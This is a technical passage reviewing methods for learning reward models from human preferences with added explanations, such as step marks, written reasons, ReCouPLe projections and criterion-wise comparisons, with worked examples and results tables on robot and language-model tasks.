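In Car Racing, a person may call a 20-step clip unsafe because the car touches the grass on the last step. The label covers the whole clip, so the reward model has to infer which step made it unsafe. This is credit assignment, the problem of dividing the credit or blame for an outcome among the steps before it. People can help by pointing to the moment or naming the feature that decided their preference.

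### How a comparison spreads the blame

The Bradley–Terry formula adds up the rewards of all the steps in a clip, so every step affects the total equally. Suppose each step has its own score, starting at 0, and a person prefers a safe clip to the one that ends on the grass. Training raises the scores of all 20 steps in the safe clip and lowers the scores of all 20 steps in the other by the same amount. When each step scores 0.075 in the safe clip and −0.075 in the other, the totals are 3 apart and the model gives the person's answer a probability of about 0.95. The step on the grass then has the same score as the 19 harmless steps before it.

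A real reward model gives similar steps similar scores. This helps if the two cars drove identically until the last step, because the 19 steps they share cancel out and the grass takes the blame. But clips of different drives usually differ in other ways too. Suppose the safe car drove slowly for 20 steps, while the other drove fast for 19 steps and then touched the grass. With one score for each type of step, training until the totals are 3 apart gives this result:

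| Type of step | In the safe clip | In the unsafe clip | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, on the road | 20 | 0 | 0.079 |
| Fast, on the road | 0 | 19 | −0.075 |
| On the grass | 0 | 1 | −0.004 |

Each score changes in proportion to how often that type of step occurs, so the score for fast driving falls 19 times as much as the score for the grass. The model predicts the person's answer well but gives the grass a higher score than fast driving on the road.

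One more comparison can correct this. If the person prefers 20 fast steps on the road to 20 slow ones, with a graded label of 0.75, each fast step should score 0.055 more than a slow one. For the unsafe clip to stay 3 below the safe one, the grass must then score about 4 below slow driving. So comparisons can locate a danger, but only if the person is shown the right pairs. A person who picks out the one bad step among 20 gives up to log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information, while a strict preference gives at most one bit.

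### Marking the steps that mattered

In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), people mark the steps in both clips that were important for their decision. The mark e is 1 for each step the person selected and 0 for every other step.

To compare these marks with the reward model, Karalus calculates a saliency score ξ for each step. It measures how much the predicted reward would change if the numbers describing the state and action changed slightly. The program takes the slope of the reward with respect to each number, averages it over 16 slightly altered copies of the clip to make it more stable, and adds up the absolute values. The sigmoid function σ(ξ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ξ)) turns the score into a predicted mark, and the annotation loss for the step is

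L_mark = −[e log σ(ξ) + (1 − e) log(1 − σ(ξ))]

Another term, L_sparse, penalises the total saliency, since people usually consider only a few steps important. The full loss is

L = L_pref + 0.25 L_mark + 0.23 L_sparse

where L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss for the comparison.

A mark means a step mattered, but not that it was bad. The annotation loss therefore makes the reward model more sensitive to the step without directly lowering the step's reward. This works well at the edge of the road, where a small change in position should change the reward a lot. Deep in the grass, a correct model might give every position the same low reward, so the slope and ξ would both be 0. If the person marks a step there, the loss is 0.69 and falls only if the reward starts to vary where it should be flat.

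A designer could use the marks more directly by adding up the rewards of only the marked steps when predicting the preference. In the example above, if a person marked only the grass step in that clip, fast driving would get no blame.

The step a person should mark depends on what the agent is learning. The car may end up on the grass because it entered a bend too fast ten steps earlier. A reward model should give a low score to the grass, because a planner that looks far enough ahead will then slow down before the bend. For a directly trained policy, the person should mark the earlier acceleration, since that was the mistake. Instructions to mark "important" steps leave this choice to the person.

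Karalus tested the method on three simulated robots that learn to move (Walker, HalfCheetah and Hopper), with 700 comparisons of clips of up to 50 steps. Average performance during training was higher for all three robots than with plain preferences, but over ten runs the confidence intervals were clearly separate only for Hopper. Both methods eventually reached the same reward, so the marks only made learning faster. In further tests with simulated mistakes and other irrational answers, the marks produced a significant gain in many cases.

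These experiments did not involve people or unsafe states. A program chose the preferred clip using the true reward and produced the marks by analysing which steps mattered to a trained policy. That analysis uses slopes, as the saliency scores do, so the simulated marks may fit those scores better than a person's marks would.

People can also mark a moment without answering a question, by taking control of a robot when its behaviour worries them. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns these interventions into comparisons between moments of the same run. One version assumes that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the person steps in, so each moment counts as better than the ones after it. A run of 20 steps gives 19 comparisons between neighbouring steps, or 190 if the program compares every pair.

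The steady decline is a strong assumption. If the island robot walks along the beach for ten steps and then turns towards the sea, the first nine steps did not bring it gradually closer to danger. Another version therefore assumes that the behaviour improves to a peak and then declines. The program alternates between estimating where the peak was and retraining its value function, which scores the robot's behaviour at each moment. For the island robot, the peak should fall near the turn. An intervention, which ideally comes before any harm, can show roughly where the approach to a danger begins, but not what the danger is.

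### Finding the moment from a comment

People do not need to mark steps if a program can identify them from a comment. *PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people add a written explanation to each preference and uses the language model GPT-4 to interpret it.

In their main experiment, a simulated robot has to reach a star while moving among three people. GPT-4 receives the comment and a list of three features: distance to the goal, distance to humans and speed. For each feature the comment refers to, GPT-4 returns whether the robot behaved well and whether the feature's value was high or low. One participant wrote that the preferred robot was less close to hitting a human or wall and moved more slowly. GPT-4 returned "distance to human, positive, high" and "speed, positive, low".

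The program then calculates the feature's value at every step of the preferred clip and finds the stretch where it is highest or lowest. This stretch, which has a fixed length, is called a highlight. In the example, the program highlights the part where the robot was furthest from people and the part where it was slowest, and treats both as good. The loss is

L = L_pref − α₊ H₊ + α₋ H₋

where H₊ and H₋ are the summed predicted rewards of the good and bad highlights, with less weight on their earlier steps. With positive weights α₊ and α₋, training raises the reward of good highlights and lowers that of bad ones. (The paper prints these two signs the other way round, which fits its stated aim only if the weights are negative.)

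The highlights concentrate the credit on a few steps, but the two extra terms push a score with the same strength no matter how high or low it already is. A graded label sets a gap between scores at which training should stop, whereas here the size of the gap depends on the weights α₊ and α₋ and on how long training lasts.

The more serious problem for safety is that the program searches only the preferred clip. Suppose the robot passes 0.3 metres from a person in the rejected clip and stays between 1.5 and 4 metres away in the preferred one. If the participant praises the greater distance, the program highlights the part of the preferred clip where the robot is about 4 metres away. It does not highlight the near miss, and the agent does not learn from the comment whether 1 metre would be acceptable. The program highlights a moment as bad only if the participant criticises the clip they preferred,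 for instance because the robot still came unnecessarily close to a group.

Holk and colleagues first tested the method with a program that answered the comparisons, made errors 10 per cent of the time and supplied the highlighted features. In two simulated tasks, the method learned faster with 200 comparisons than plain preference learning did with 400. In the Cheetah task, which simulates a running robot, it reached a final reward of 2,378. Training on the highlighted features without the preferences reached only 635 with 200 queries and 968 with 400, so the features did not replace the preferences.

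The researchers then recruited 40 people online and gave half of them the version with comments and half the version without. Each participant answered 20 comparisons, or 400 per group. The agent trained with comments reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for plain preferences. When the researchers used only the safety-related features, the robot also kept a higher "social force", a setting that pushes it away from people. The choice of features can therefore make the robot more cautious, but the researchers themselves decided to ignore the participants' other reasons.

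GPT-4 agreed with a human reader on the feature in 85.7 per cent of cases, on whether the robot had behaved well in 77.1 per cent, and on whether the feature was high or low in 80 per cent. These figures match 30, 27 and 28 out of 35, so the check was probably small. The person had not mentioned more than a tenth of the features GPT-4 identified. Adding a feature in this way can highlight an ordinary moment, whereas missing one only leaves the program with the preference label and no reason.

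### Asking which feature decided the preference

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, did without a language model by also asking people, after each comparison, which feature was most responsible for their preference. They applied this to driving style, with seven features such as speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The reward is linear, meaning it is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a weight θ.

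Let D_f be the absolute difference between the two clips on feature f. Basu and colleagues assume that people name a feature with probability

P(f) = exp(β θ_f D_f) / Σᵢ exp(β θᵢ Dᵢ)

where β says how reliably they identify the right one. The program starts with a probability for each possible set of weights and updates it after every answer.

For example, suppose the preferred car stays one unit farther from other cars and one unit closer to the middle of its lane. One hypothesis gives distance to other cars a weight of 3 and lane position a weight of 1, and another swaps these weights. Both predict a reward gap of 4, so the preference cannot distinguish between them. If the person names the distance to other cars as the reason, that answer has a probability of 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.12 under the second, with β = 1. Even odds then become 7.4 to 1 in favor of the first hypothesis.

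In the user study, ten students answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the added feature question. They then compared the two resulting driving styles in ten new situations and chose the one learned with feature questions 74 per cent of the time. They also rated it higher for how well it combined safety and efficiency.

A small pilot study found that people compared clips more accurately when they were also asked the feature question. According to the estimated reliabilities, they would choose the better of two clips whose rewards differ by 1 about 99.6 per cent of the time with the feature question and 83 per cent without it. Thinking about the reason may have helped, but the program had also selected different clips for the two conditions, and those with feature questions were easier to compare because they differed in only a few features.

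The answer shows the agent which feature matters but, like a plain comparison, does not set a boundary between safe and unsafe values. The study is also a weak test of learning about danger because, when generating the clips, the researchers excluded reward functions that encouraged crashes.

### Using the features that people leave out

The features a reason leaves out are also informative. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) assume that a feature the person does not mention did not affect the preference. The program can then swap that feature between the two options and keep the same label.

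This addresses the toy-box example of causal confusion, in which the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. If they give size as the reason, the program adds a second pair in which a large blue box beats a small red one. In a linear reward model, the first pair supports the effect of size plus the effect of colour, and the second supports size minus colour. The best fit to both gives colour a weight of zero. If there are six features and the person mentions one, a single answer allows up to 31 such swaps.

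Peng and colleagues combine the swaps with direct questions about each feature, such as whether the person prefers the colour of mushroom A or mushroom B. The loss is a weighted average of the losses on the overall preferences and on these feature preferences, and equal weights worked best. In simulations of choosing mushrooms, the full method needed fewer examples than learning from plain comparisons, especially when only one of the six features mattered. It also learned faster in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from descriptions written by real people.

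A study with 36 people confirmed the advantage on the mushroom task. However, the researchers gave participants the reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so they did not have to work out why they preferred one. Each choice was also a single decision between two mushrooms, so the task did not require dividing blame among the steps of a clip.

The assumption about unmentioned features is dangerous when there are several hazards. Suppose one car drives onto the grass and hits a pothole, the other drives cleanly, and the person mentions only the grass. The program swaps the pothole to the other car and creates a second pair, in which a car on the grass is still labelled worse than a car that hits a pothole on the road. By the same arithmetic as with the boxes, the best fit to these two pairs gives the pothole a weight of zero. DROPJ needs people to name only the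 most severe reason, so its answers would not suit this kind of swap. A designer could avoid the problem by swapping only features that cannot be hazards, such as the colour of the car.

Swapping is also harder for clips than for mushrooms. A program can exchange the colours of two mushrooms in a table of features, but it can't exchange the speeds of two cars without changing where they end up.

### Predicting reason tags

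Nayak and colleagues train the reward model to predict reasons as an additional task. Their simulated robot must drive off-road to a goal and avoid fixed obstacles. A person compares two clips with the same start, goal and obstacles, then ticks the reasons for preferring one, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness.

The program stores the ticks as a vector c with one entry for each of the K reasons. If the list consists of those three reasons, (1, 0, 1) means the person chose the clip for its safe clearance and smoothness. The vector describes only the preferred clip.

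The reward model starts from measurements such as progress, distance to the goal and smallest distance to an obstacle. A shared network layer turns the measurements at step t into an internal representation hₜ. One output, or "head", calculates the step's reward from hₜ. The other averages hₜ over the whole clip and predicts a probability ĉₖ for each reason. The reason loss for a comparison is

L_reason = −Σₖ [cₖ log ĉₖ + (1 − cₖ) log(1 − ĉₖ)]

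If the predictions for (1, 0, 1) are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, this loss is 0.22 + 0.36 + 0.51 = 1.09. The complete loss is

L = L_pref + 0.2 L_reason + 0.001 L_reg

where L_reg is the penalty on large and abruptly changing rewards. The example therefore adds about 0.22 for the reasons.

The predicted reasons can influence the reward only through the shared layer, which has to represent clearance well enough to predict the safety tag. The reward head may still not use that information, or may use it wrongly. Averaging over steps also recreates the credit problem, because the reason loss has the same slope with respect to hₜ at every step. If a robot passes close to a rock in one step out of 20, the average changes by a twentieth of the change in hₜ at that step, and nothing in the training data identifies the step.

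The researchers collected 350 comparisons and used 90 per cent of them for training. They trained policies on the environment's reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned human reward. They trained reward models with and without the reason loss and the penalty to isolate the effect of the reasons. Success means reaching the goal without a collision. Three annotators also compared matched runs without knowing which policy produced each one. The last column gives the share of their choices that each policy won.

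| Human reward weight | Training loss | Obstacle clearance | Success | Annotators' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Preferences only | 1.82 | 66.7% | 33.1% |
| 0.1 | With reasons | 1.90 | 73.3% | 65.4% |
| 0.1 | With penalty | 1.80 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.1 | With both | 1.99 | 78.3% | 67.2% |
| 0.2 | Preferences only | 1.78 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.2 | With reasons | 2.01 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| 0.2 | With penalty | 2.05 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
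| 0.2 | With both | 2.18 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to plain preferences improved all three measures at both weights. The annotators' preference rose most, from 33 to 65 per cent at one weight and from 23 to 67 per cent at the other. But the penalty, which requires no extra answers from people, raised success and the annotators' preference more than the reasons did. With the penalty already in place, adding reasons increased the clearance slightly and left the annotators' preference about the same. Success rose by 3 percentage points at the lower weight and fell by 8 at the higher one.

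The differences in success are also uncertain. The percentages and their reported standard deviations are consistent with two sets of 30 runs, or 60 runs per row. If so, the rise from 66.7 to 78.3 per cent is seven more successful runs, or about 1.4 standard errors. The drop from 81.7 to 73.3 per cent is five fewer, which could easily be due to chance.

Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty alone is a strong alternative. The results also don't show whether the content of the reasons matters, since an extra prediction task can stabilise a small network much as a penalty does. Training another model with the same tags randomly shuffled among the clips would help to settle this. If the shuffled tags helped as much as the original ones, the content of the reasons would not explain the improvement.

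The experiment also provides little evidence about how an agent learns of an unknown danger. The environment's reward already penalised collisions and driving close to obstacles, and the reward model received the distance to the nearest obstacle as an input. The reasons could adjust how much room the robot left, but the robot did not need them to learn that obstacles were dangerous.

### Dangers in the rejected clip and off the list

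When a person prefers a clip for its "safe clearance", the reason describes the safe clip they chose. The rejected clip may contain a near miss, or it may also be safe but with slightly less clearance. Nayak and colleagues' reason head receives the same tag in both cases. The tag could even be correct for every preferred clip in the data, and the head could then predict it perfectly without learning to recognise a near miss.

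Asking what was wrong with the rejected clip would fix this part of the problem. If the person marks step 12 and ticks "pothole", the agent has an example of an unsafe step and its cause. The reward model could learn from that step directly instead of spreading the blame across all 20 steps. The other 19 steps should count as safe only if the person has checked them, since people may stop looking after they find one hazard. None of the experiments above collected both the moment and the feature from people.

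A fixed list of features can also leave out a hazard that a person has noticed. The participant in Holk and colleagues' study mentioned "a human/wall", but the list contained no distance to walls, so GPT-4 returned only the distance to humans. None of Basu and colleagues' seven driving features describes ice, so a person who sees a car skid on ice might blame its speed. The agent would then learn to drive more slowly even on dry roads, and still could not recognise ice.

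Letting people skip the question avoids such misleading answers. In one of Basu and colleagues' simulations, an "I don't know" option raised the probability assigned to the true reward from 0.012 to 0.016 after 40 questions. When the program also tried to predict who would skip and chose its questions accordingly, the probability fell to 0.003. But skipping only keeps the program from learning something false about the ice. To teach it the truth, the person needs a way to name a hazard that is not on the list. For this reason, Hwang and colleagues represent written reasons as directions in an embedding space, where a program can compare them with clips.

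## Learning from reasons in free text

To compare a written reason with a clip, Hwang and colleagues turn both into vectors, which are lists of numbers.

### From a sentence to a direction

A language encoder is a network that has learned from large amounts of text to turn a sentence into a vector, called its embedding. Hwang and colleagues use the encoder of T5, a pretrained language model. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, although no single number in a vector has an agreed meaning. The program measures how similar the directions are with the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers of two vectors and adds the results. For vectors of length 1, the dot product is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. "Avoids collisions" and "does not hit anything" should therefore score close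 to 1, although they share no words.

The researchers call their method ReCouPLe, short for Reason-based Confusion Mitigation in Preference Learning. It uses three vectors:

- θ is the embedding of the task instruction, such as "pick up the larger cube".
- ψ is the embedding of the reason.
- φ is the vector of a clip. A second network turns each state and action into a vector and combines these over the clip.

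The reward of a clip is the dot product φ·θ. T5 stays fixed, so training changes only the network that produces φ. For each comparison, the program splits φ into a part along the reason and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ and φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. ReCouPLe trains the clip network so that only r∥ accounts for the preference.

### A worked example with two dimensions

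Suppose the reason "avoids collisions" has the vector ψ = (1, 0) and the instruction "drive to the goal" has the vector θ = (0.8, 0.6). A person prefers clip A to clip B because A avoids collisions. The car in A also happens to be blue, and the clip network encodes colour in the second number of each clip's vector. Since ψ lies along the first axis, φ∥ keeps the first number and φ⊥ keeps the second.

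| | A, no collision | B, collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip vector φ | (1, 3) | (−1, 0) | |
| Reward along the reason, r∥ | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| Remaining reward, r⊥ | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Total reward | 2.6 | −0.8 | 3.4 |

Ordinary preference learning uses only the total. A gap of 3.4 gives the person's answer a probability of 0.97, so the loss is only 0.03 and training changes the model very little. But more than half of the gap comes from the colour. If the colliding car were the blue one, A would score 0.8 and B 1.0, and the model would rank the collision higher. This is another case of causal confusion, which the person's reason should help to correct.

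The reason loss is the usual cross-entropy loss with r∥ in place of the total reward:

L_reason = −log σ(r∥(A) − r∥(B))

where A is the preferred clip and σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example, this loss is 0.18. It widens the gap along the reason but does nothing about the colour, so ReCouPLe adds a consistency loss in one of two versions. The equality version, ReCouPLe-EC, penalises any difference in the remainder:

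L_eq = (r⊥(A) − r⊥(B))²

Here that is 1.8² = 3.24. The inequality version, ReCouPLe-IC, only encourages the gap along the reason to be larger than the gap in the remainder. Let d∥ and d⊥ be these two gaps, counted as preferred clip minus rejected clip. Then

S = exp(d∥) / (exp(d∥) + exp(d⊥)) and L_ineq = −log S + L_pref

where L_pref is the ordinary preference loss on the total reward. In the example, S is 0.45 and L_ineq is 0.80 + 0.03 = 0.83. For a given d∥, L_ineq is lowest when d⊥ is 0, but it penalises small differences much less than L_eq does. With d∥ = 3, a remainder gap of 1 adds only 0.05 to L_ineq and a full 1 to L_eq. This tolerance is useful when the careful car was also slower, because speed is a legitimate part of the reward even in a pair that a collision decided.

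The last term keeps the whole reward from collapsing into the direction of the reason:

L_ratio = max(0, |r∥| / (|r∥| + |r⊥| + ε) − α)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and α is the largest share the reason may have. The complete loss is L_reason plus weighted versions of L_ratio and one consistency loss.

Training might move the clips to (2, 1.5) and (−2, 1.5). The clips then differ by 3.2 along the reason and both have a remainder of 0.9, so the colour no longer affects the comparison. The reason's share is 1.6 / 2.5 = 0.64 in each clip. If α were 0.5, the ratio penalty would be 0.14, and training could remove it by raising the remainder of both clips equally.

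### Cubes that swap colours

Hwang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm and two cubes of different size and colour. The arm had to pick up, place, push or pull the larger cube. In training, the larger cube was always red in the picking and pulling tasks and always blue in the other two. In testing, the colours were swapped. The table shows reward accuracy after the swap, which is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the correct clip higher. All figures are averaged over three training runs, and those in the last two columns are also averaged over the four tasks.

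| Method | Pick, trained on two tasks | Place, trained on two tasks | Four tasks | Four tasks, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 0.600 | 0.820 | 0.864 | 0.705 |
| Reason as an extra feature | 0.620 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.889 |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 0.820 | 0.940 | 0.878 | 0.985 |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 0.633 | 0.807 | 0.819 | 0.985 |

The method in the second row adapts pragmatic feature preferences by adding a loss that makes the preferred clip score higher on φ·ψ. In the two-task setting, this loss hardly helped, while ReCouPLe-EC raised accuracy on Pick from 0.60 to 0.82.

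When the model was given the cubes' measured size and colour and trained on all four tasks, ReCouPLe-EC's advantage shrank to about one percentage point. The additional tasks probably made colour a less useful shortcut when learning from plain preferences. Reasons helped far more when the model worked from images. Most of the benefit also depends on the consistency loss. Without it, accuracy in the four-task setting fell to 0.745, well below that of the model trained without reasons.

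ReCouPLe-EC reached an accuracy of 0.783 on Pick with reasons for only a quarter of the pairs. Accuracy rose to 0.867 with 16 different phrasings per task, including negations such as "smaller cube is not picked" and sentences that mentioned the misleading colour. Increasing the comparisons to 2,000 pairs per task raised accuracy to 0.913, compared with 0.693 for preferences only.

However, no person wrote any of these reasons. In the main test, a program attached "the cube is larger" to every pair, and the task instruction already mentioned the larger cube. Because the sentence never changed, it carried no information about the individual pair, and a designer could have supplied it once before training. This may be why a quarter of the reasons worked almost as well as all of them. The experiment shows that ReCouPLe can use a correct cause when it has one, but not that people's varied explanations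 would provide it.

The cube tests also involve no hazard, since picking up the smaller cube is a mistake but damages nothing. Every pair contrasts one correct clip with one incorrect clip. An agent learning about danger would also see pairs in which both clips are unsafe or the safer clip is worse in other respects.

### Carrying a reason over to a new task

If people say "avoids collisions" about several tasks, an agent should be able to apply the reason to a task for which it has no preference labels. Hwang and colleagues trained a reward model on three tasks with a small puck: pushing it to a goal, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall. They then tested the model on lifting the puck with no wall in the way. A program again wrote the reasons, but this time it drew them at random from several that applied, such as "clears wall with puck lifted", with a higher chance of drawing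 those that contributed more to the difference in reward.

On the new task, accuracy with preferences only was 0.547, little better than guessing. It was 0.627 with ReCouPLe-IC and 0.663 with ReCouPLe-EC. The improvement is encouraging but uncertain, because the test set for each task had only 100 pairs. If the results were independent, the 12-point difference between preferences only and ReCouPLe-EC would be about 1.7 standard errors.

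In another test with these tasks, the background colour indicated the correct answer during training and then changed. On pushing, ReCouPLe-IC scored 0.793, ReCouPLe-EC 0.713 and ordinary preference learning 0.233. The researchers recommend the equality version when a few reasons recur and the clips differ little in other ways, and the inequality version when the reasons are varied. Human comments about driving are more likely to be varied.

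### Comparing on criteria that people name

A person who must choose the better of two clips overall has to weigh their merits against each other. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the example of a robot that puts toast on a plate. In one clip it grabs the toast with its fingers, which is unhygienic, and in the other it uses a spatula but drops the toast. Under their method, FPL, a person writes down criteria such as hygiene or speed and says which clip is better on each.

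A single reward model scores a run τ on any criterion l that someone describes in words. If τ₁ is the better run on criterion l, the loss for that answer is

L = −log σ(r(τ₁ | l) − r(τ₂ | l))

The program sums this loss over the criteria named for the pair. It then trains a policy to reproduce recorded runs, with each run's scores written into the instruction. For example, an instruction might end with "speed: 0.5" and "hygiene: −2.1". When the robot is in use, the designer writes in the scores the robot should aim for.

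The researchers ran each method 20 times on each of four tasks with a real robot arm. They compared FPL with a method that learns from a single overall preference per pair. They first gave that method the same pairs as FPL, then many more pairs to make up for the extra labels that FPL collects.

| Task | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more pairs | FPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
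| Plating toast | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Folding shorts | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Putting a cube in the requested bowl | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average success | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The next best method, copying the demonstrations and the successful runs, averaged 0.37. The bowl task favours FPL by design, because the robot cannot learn from an overall preference which of three bowls someone will request. But without that task, FPL still averaged 0.73, compared with 0.40 for copying.

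Part of the gain comes from giving the policy a separate score for each criterion. In a simulated task with two objects, a variant that averaged these scores into one number succeeded 18 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for FPL. The variant also trained its policy differently, which may explain some of the difference. The simulated tasks used a fixed output for each criterion and no language, so only the robot experiments test the effect of wording.

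Even there, the researchers chose the criteria in advance for three of the four tasks. People wrote their own only on the toast task, where they used 41 different labels, many of them synonyms. The researchers reduced these to five for the policy: speed, smoothness, hygiene, plating quality and damage to the toast. An overall preference took about 1.85 times as long as each answer about a criterion, because people gave several of those answers per viewing of the videos. The toast data contain about five answers per pair, so at that rate a pair would take about 2.7 times as long as a single overall preference.

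Scoring damage as a separate criterion keeps safety from being lost in an overall judgement, but it doesn't set a boundary between safe and unsafe. Torne and colleagues rescale the scores on each criterion so that the recorded runs average 0. If the average run damages the toast, a score slightly above 0 may still mean damage. They also drop every answer that calls two runs equal, so the model learns nothing about damage from a pair in which both runs ruin the toast.

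### Asking for a change to one clip

People can also give a reason without comparing anything. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show a person one clip and ask how the robot should change. The person might answer "move farther from the stove".

Before anyone gives such feedback, their program has to learn what the sentences mean. It trains on pairs of clips with a sentence that describes how the second differs from the first. With φ_A and φ_B for the clips and ψ for the sentence, the main loss is

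L_align = −log σ(ψ·(φ_B − φ_A))

so the step from one clip to the other should point in the direction of the sentence. Unlike Hwang and colleagues, they also adjust T5 during this training. That raised the share of test cases in which the sentence pointed the right way from 76 to 85 per cent in one simulated environment and from 73 to 83 per cent in another. About one sentence in six still pointed the wrong way, which would be a serious error rate for a warning.

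When a person then asks for a change, the program adds the vector for their sentence, ψ, to the clip's vector, φ. The sum represents an imaginary clip with the requested change. The reward model learns to score this clip above both the original and φ + ψ′, where ψ′ is the vector for a sentence the person could have said but did not. The second comparison makes sense because someone who mentions the stove when they could have mentioned speed probably cares more about the stove.

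The sentence specifies a direction for improvement but not how far the robot should go. If the reward were linear, with weights w, the difference in reward between the new clip and the original would be w·(φ + ψ) − w·φ = w·ψ, whatever the original clip. Moving from 20 to 30 centimetres away from the stove would then increase the reward as much as moving from 2 to 2.1 metres away. Hirota and colleagues use a neural network for the reward, so the reward can level off, but the network needs feedback at different distances to learn where.

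In a study with ten people and a real robot arm that had to fetch a spoon without hitting a pan, users rated the language method 23.9 per cent higher on average than ordinary comparisons. They also took 11.3 per cent less time per question because they watched one clip instead of two. These results first appeared in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024). The later version lets the program choose which clip to show, which raised the ratings by another 8.31 per cent.

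For this arm, the researchers built the training sentences from three features: speed, distance to the pan and success with the spoon. A user could type a warning about a hot burner, but the program would have no examples connecting those words to anything in a clip. Users no longer have to choose reasons from a list, but the training data still limit which reasons the program can understand.

### Reasons for preferring a written answer

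Developers also train language models on comparisons, in which people judge two answers to the same prompt. Since the answers and the reasons are both text, one model can process them together. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added reasons to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Their loss is

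L = L_DPO − γ log π(reason | prompt, preferred answer, rejected answer)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the written reason and γ sets its importance. The model therefore practises explaining each preference as well as fitting it.

In tests with up to 12,000 comparisons, the model trained with reasons needed about 3,000 to beat the version without preference training 60 per cent of the time, while plain DPO needed about 9,000. GPT-4o decided which model won. A language model also wrote the reasons, after seeing which answer the original judges had preferred, so the reasons could not show what those judges had in mind.

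The researchers checked whether the content of the reasons matters. When they shuffled the reasons among the comparisons, the resulting model won less than 1 per cent of the time against the model trained with the original reasons. When they reversed the meaning of the reasons, the resulting model won 10 per cent of the time. But training a language model to write irrelevant explanations may directly damage its answers, so the effect on a robot's reward model could be much smaller.

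Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, started from comments in which more than 7,000 annotators had described the strengths and weaknesses of individual answers. A language model broke each comment into principles, each marked yes or no, such as "accuracy of information: yes", and had to cite the words that supported each one. In a check of 126 examples, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extraction 88.9 per cent of the time.

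The reward model receives a prompt, an answer and a principle, and predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle. The reward is log P(yes) − log P(no). If P(yes) is 0.9, the reward is 2.20, and if yes and no are equally likely, it is 0. Judging a single answer therefore gives the reward a fixed zero point, which comparing answers does not.

On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, this model scored 83.6, compared with 78.5 for a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data. Part of the advantage came from the researchers giving the model a suitable principle for each category of the test. With "accuracy of information" as the principle throughout, it scored 81.9. A language model trained using principles scored 55.6 on a test of general helpfulness, compared with 47.5 for one trained with the Bradley–Terry model. This second comparison is biased towards principles, because the reward model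 that used them could reason at length before judging and the Bradley–Terry model could not.

### Vague, compound and negated reasons

A vague reason, such as "looks risky", shows that the preference is about safety but does not specify the hazard. It can still be useful. Just and colleagues found that models learned faster from general reasons than from detailed ones, probably because general reasons recur across many examples. But a vague reason, like a yes/no warning, does not resolve causal confusion.

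Wang and colleagues avoid some vagueness by discarding principles that an answer only "partially" satisfies, about 14 per cent of the total. They also keep a principle only if each of the other annotators mentioned something similar. Mainly because of this rule, only about 100,000 of 1.2 million principles remained. The rule removes personal quirks, but it would also remove a warning about oil on a race track if only one of three annotators noticed it. For safety, a designer might keep such warnings and ask the other two annotators to look again.

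Methods that turn a whole sentence into one vector have trouble when the sentence gives more than one reason. Suppose "avoids collisions" points along (1, 0), "is faster" points along (0, 1), and a sentence with both reasons points halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71). A safe clip at moderate speed, with φ = (1, 1), and a very fast clip with a collision, with φ = (−1, 3), then both have a value of 1.41 along the sentence's direction, so this direction can't be used to tell them apart. Splitting the sentence into two reasons before encoding it would avoid this, and the extraction step of Wang and colleagues already does something similar.

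Negation affects the methods differently. In ReCouPLe's projection, ψ appears twice, so replacing it with −ψ gives the same φ∥. The reason defines an axis, and the preference label determines which end is better. This makes the method robust when someone writes "does not crash" in place of "drives safely", but it also means that the program may not detect a reason that contradicts the preference. The sign is essential in Hirota and colleagues' method, because "closer to the stove" and "farther from the stove" should move the imaginary clip in opposite directions. With yes/no principles, an error can flip the reward. The answer "no" is good for "contains unsafe advice" but bad for "avoids unsafe advice", so a program that confuses the two will reward unsafe advice.

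### When "unsafe" is one direction among many

DROPJ, the method of Kazantzidis and colleagues, gives safety justifications stronger labels than default ones. ReCouPLe makes no such distinction. It represents both "avoids collisions" and "finishes sooner" as directions, and a preference given for either reason enters the loss at full strength.

How much a collision matters then depends partly on the wording of the task. The reward along the reason can be written as

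r∥ = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ) / |ψ|²

so its weight includes ψ·θ, the similarity between the reason and the instruction. In the worked example, this was 0.8. Suppose the agent gets a new instruction with θ = (0.28, 0.96), which is less similar to "avoids collisions". Take a careful clip with φ = (2, 1.5) and a faster one with a collision and φ = (−2, 3.5):

| | Careful | Fast, with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 2.5 | 0.5 |
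| New instruction | 2.0 | 2.8 |

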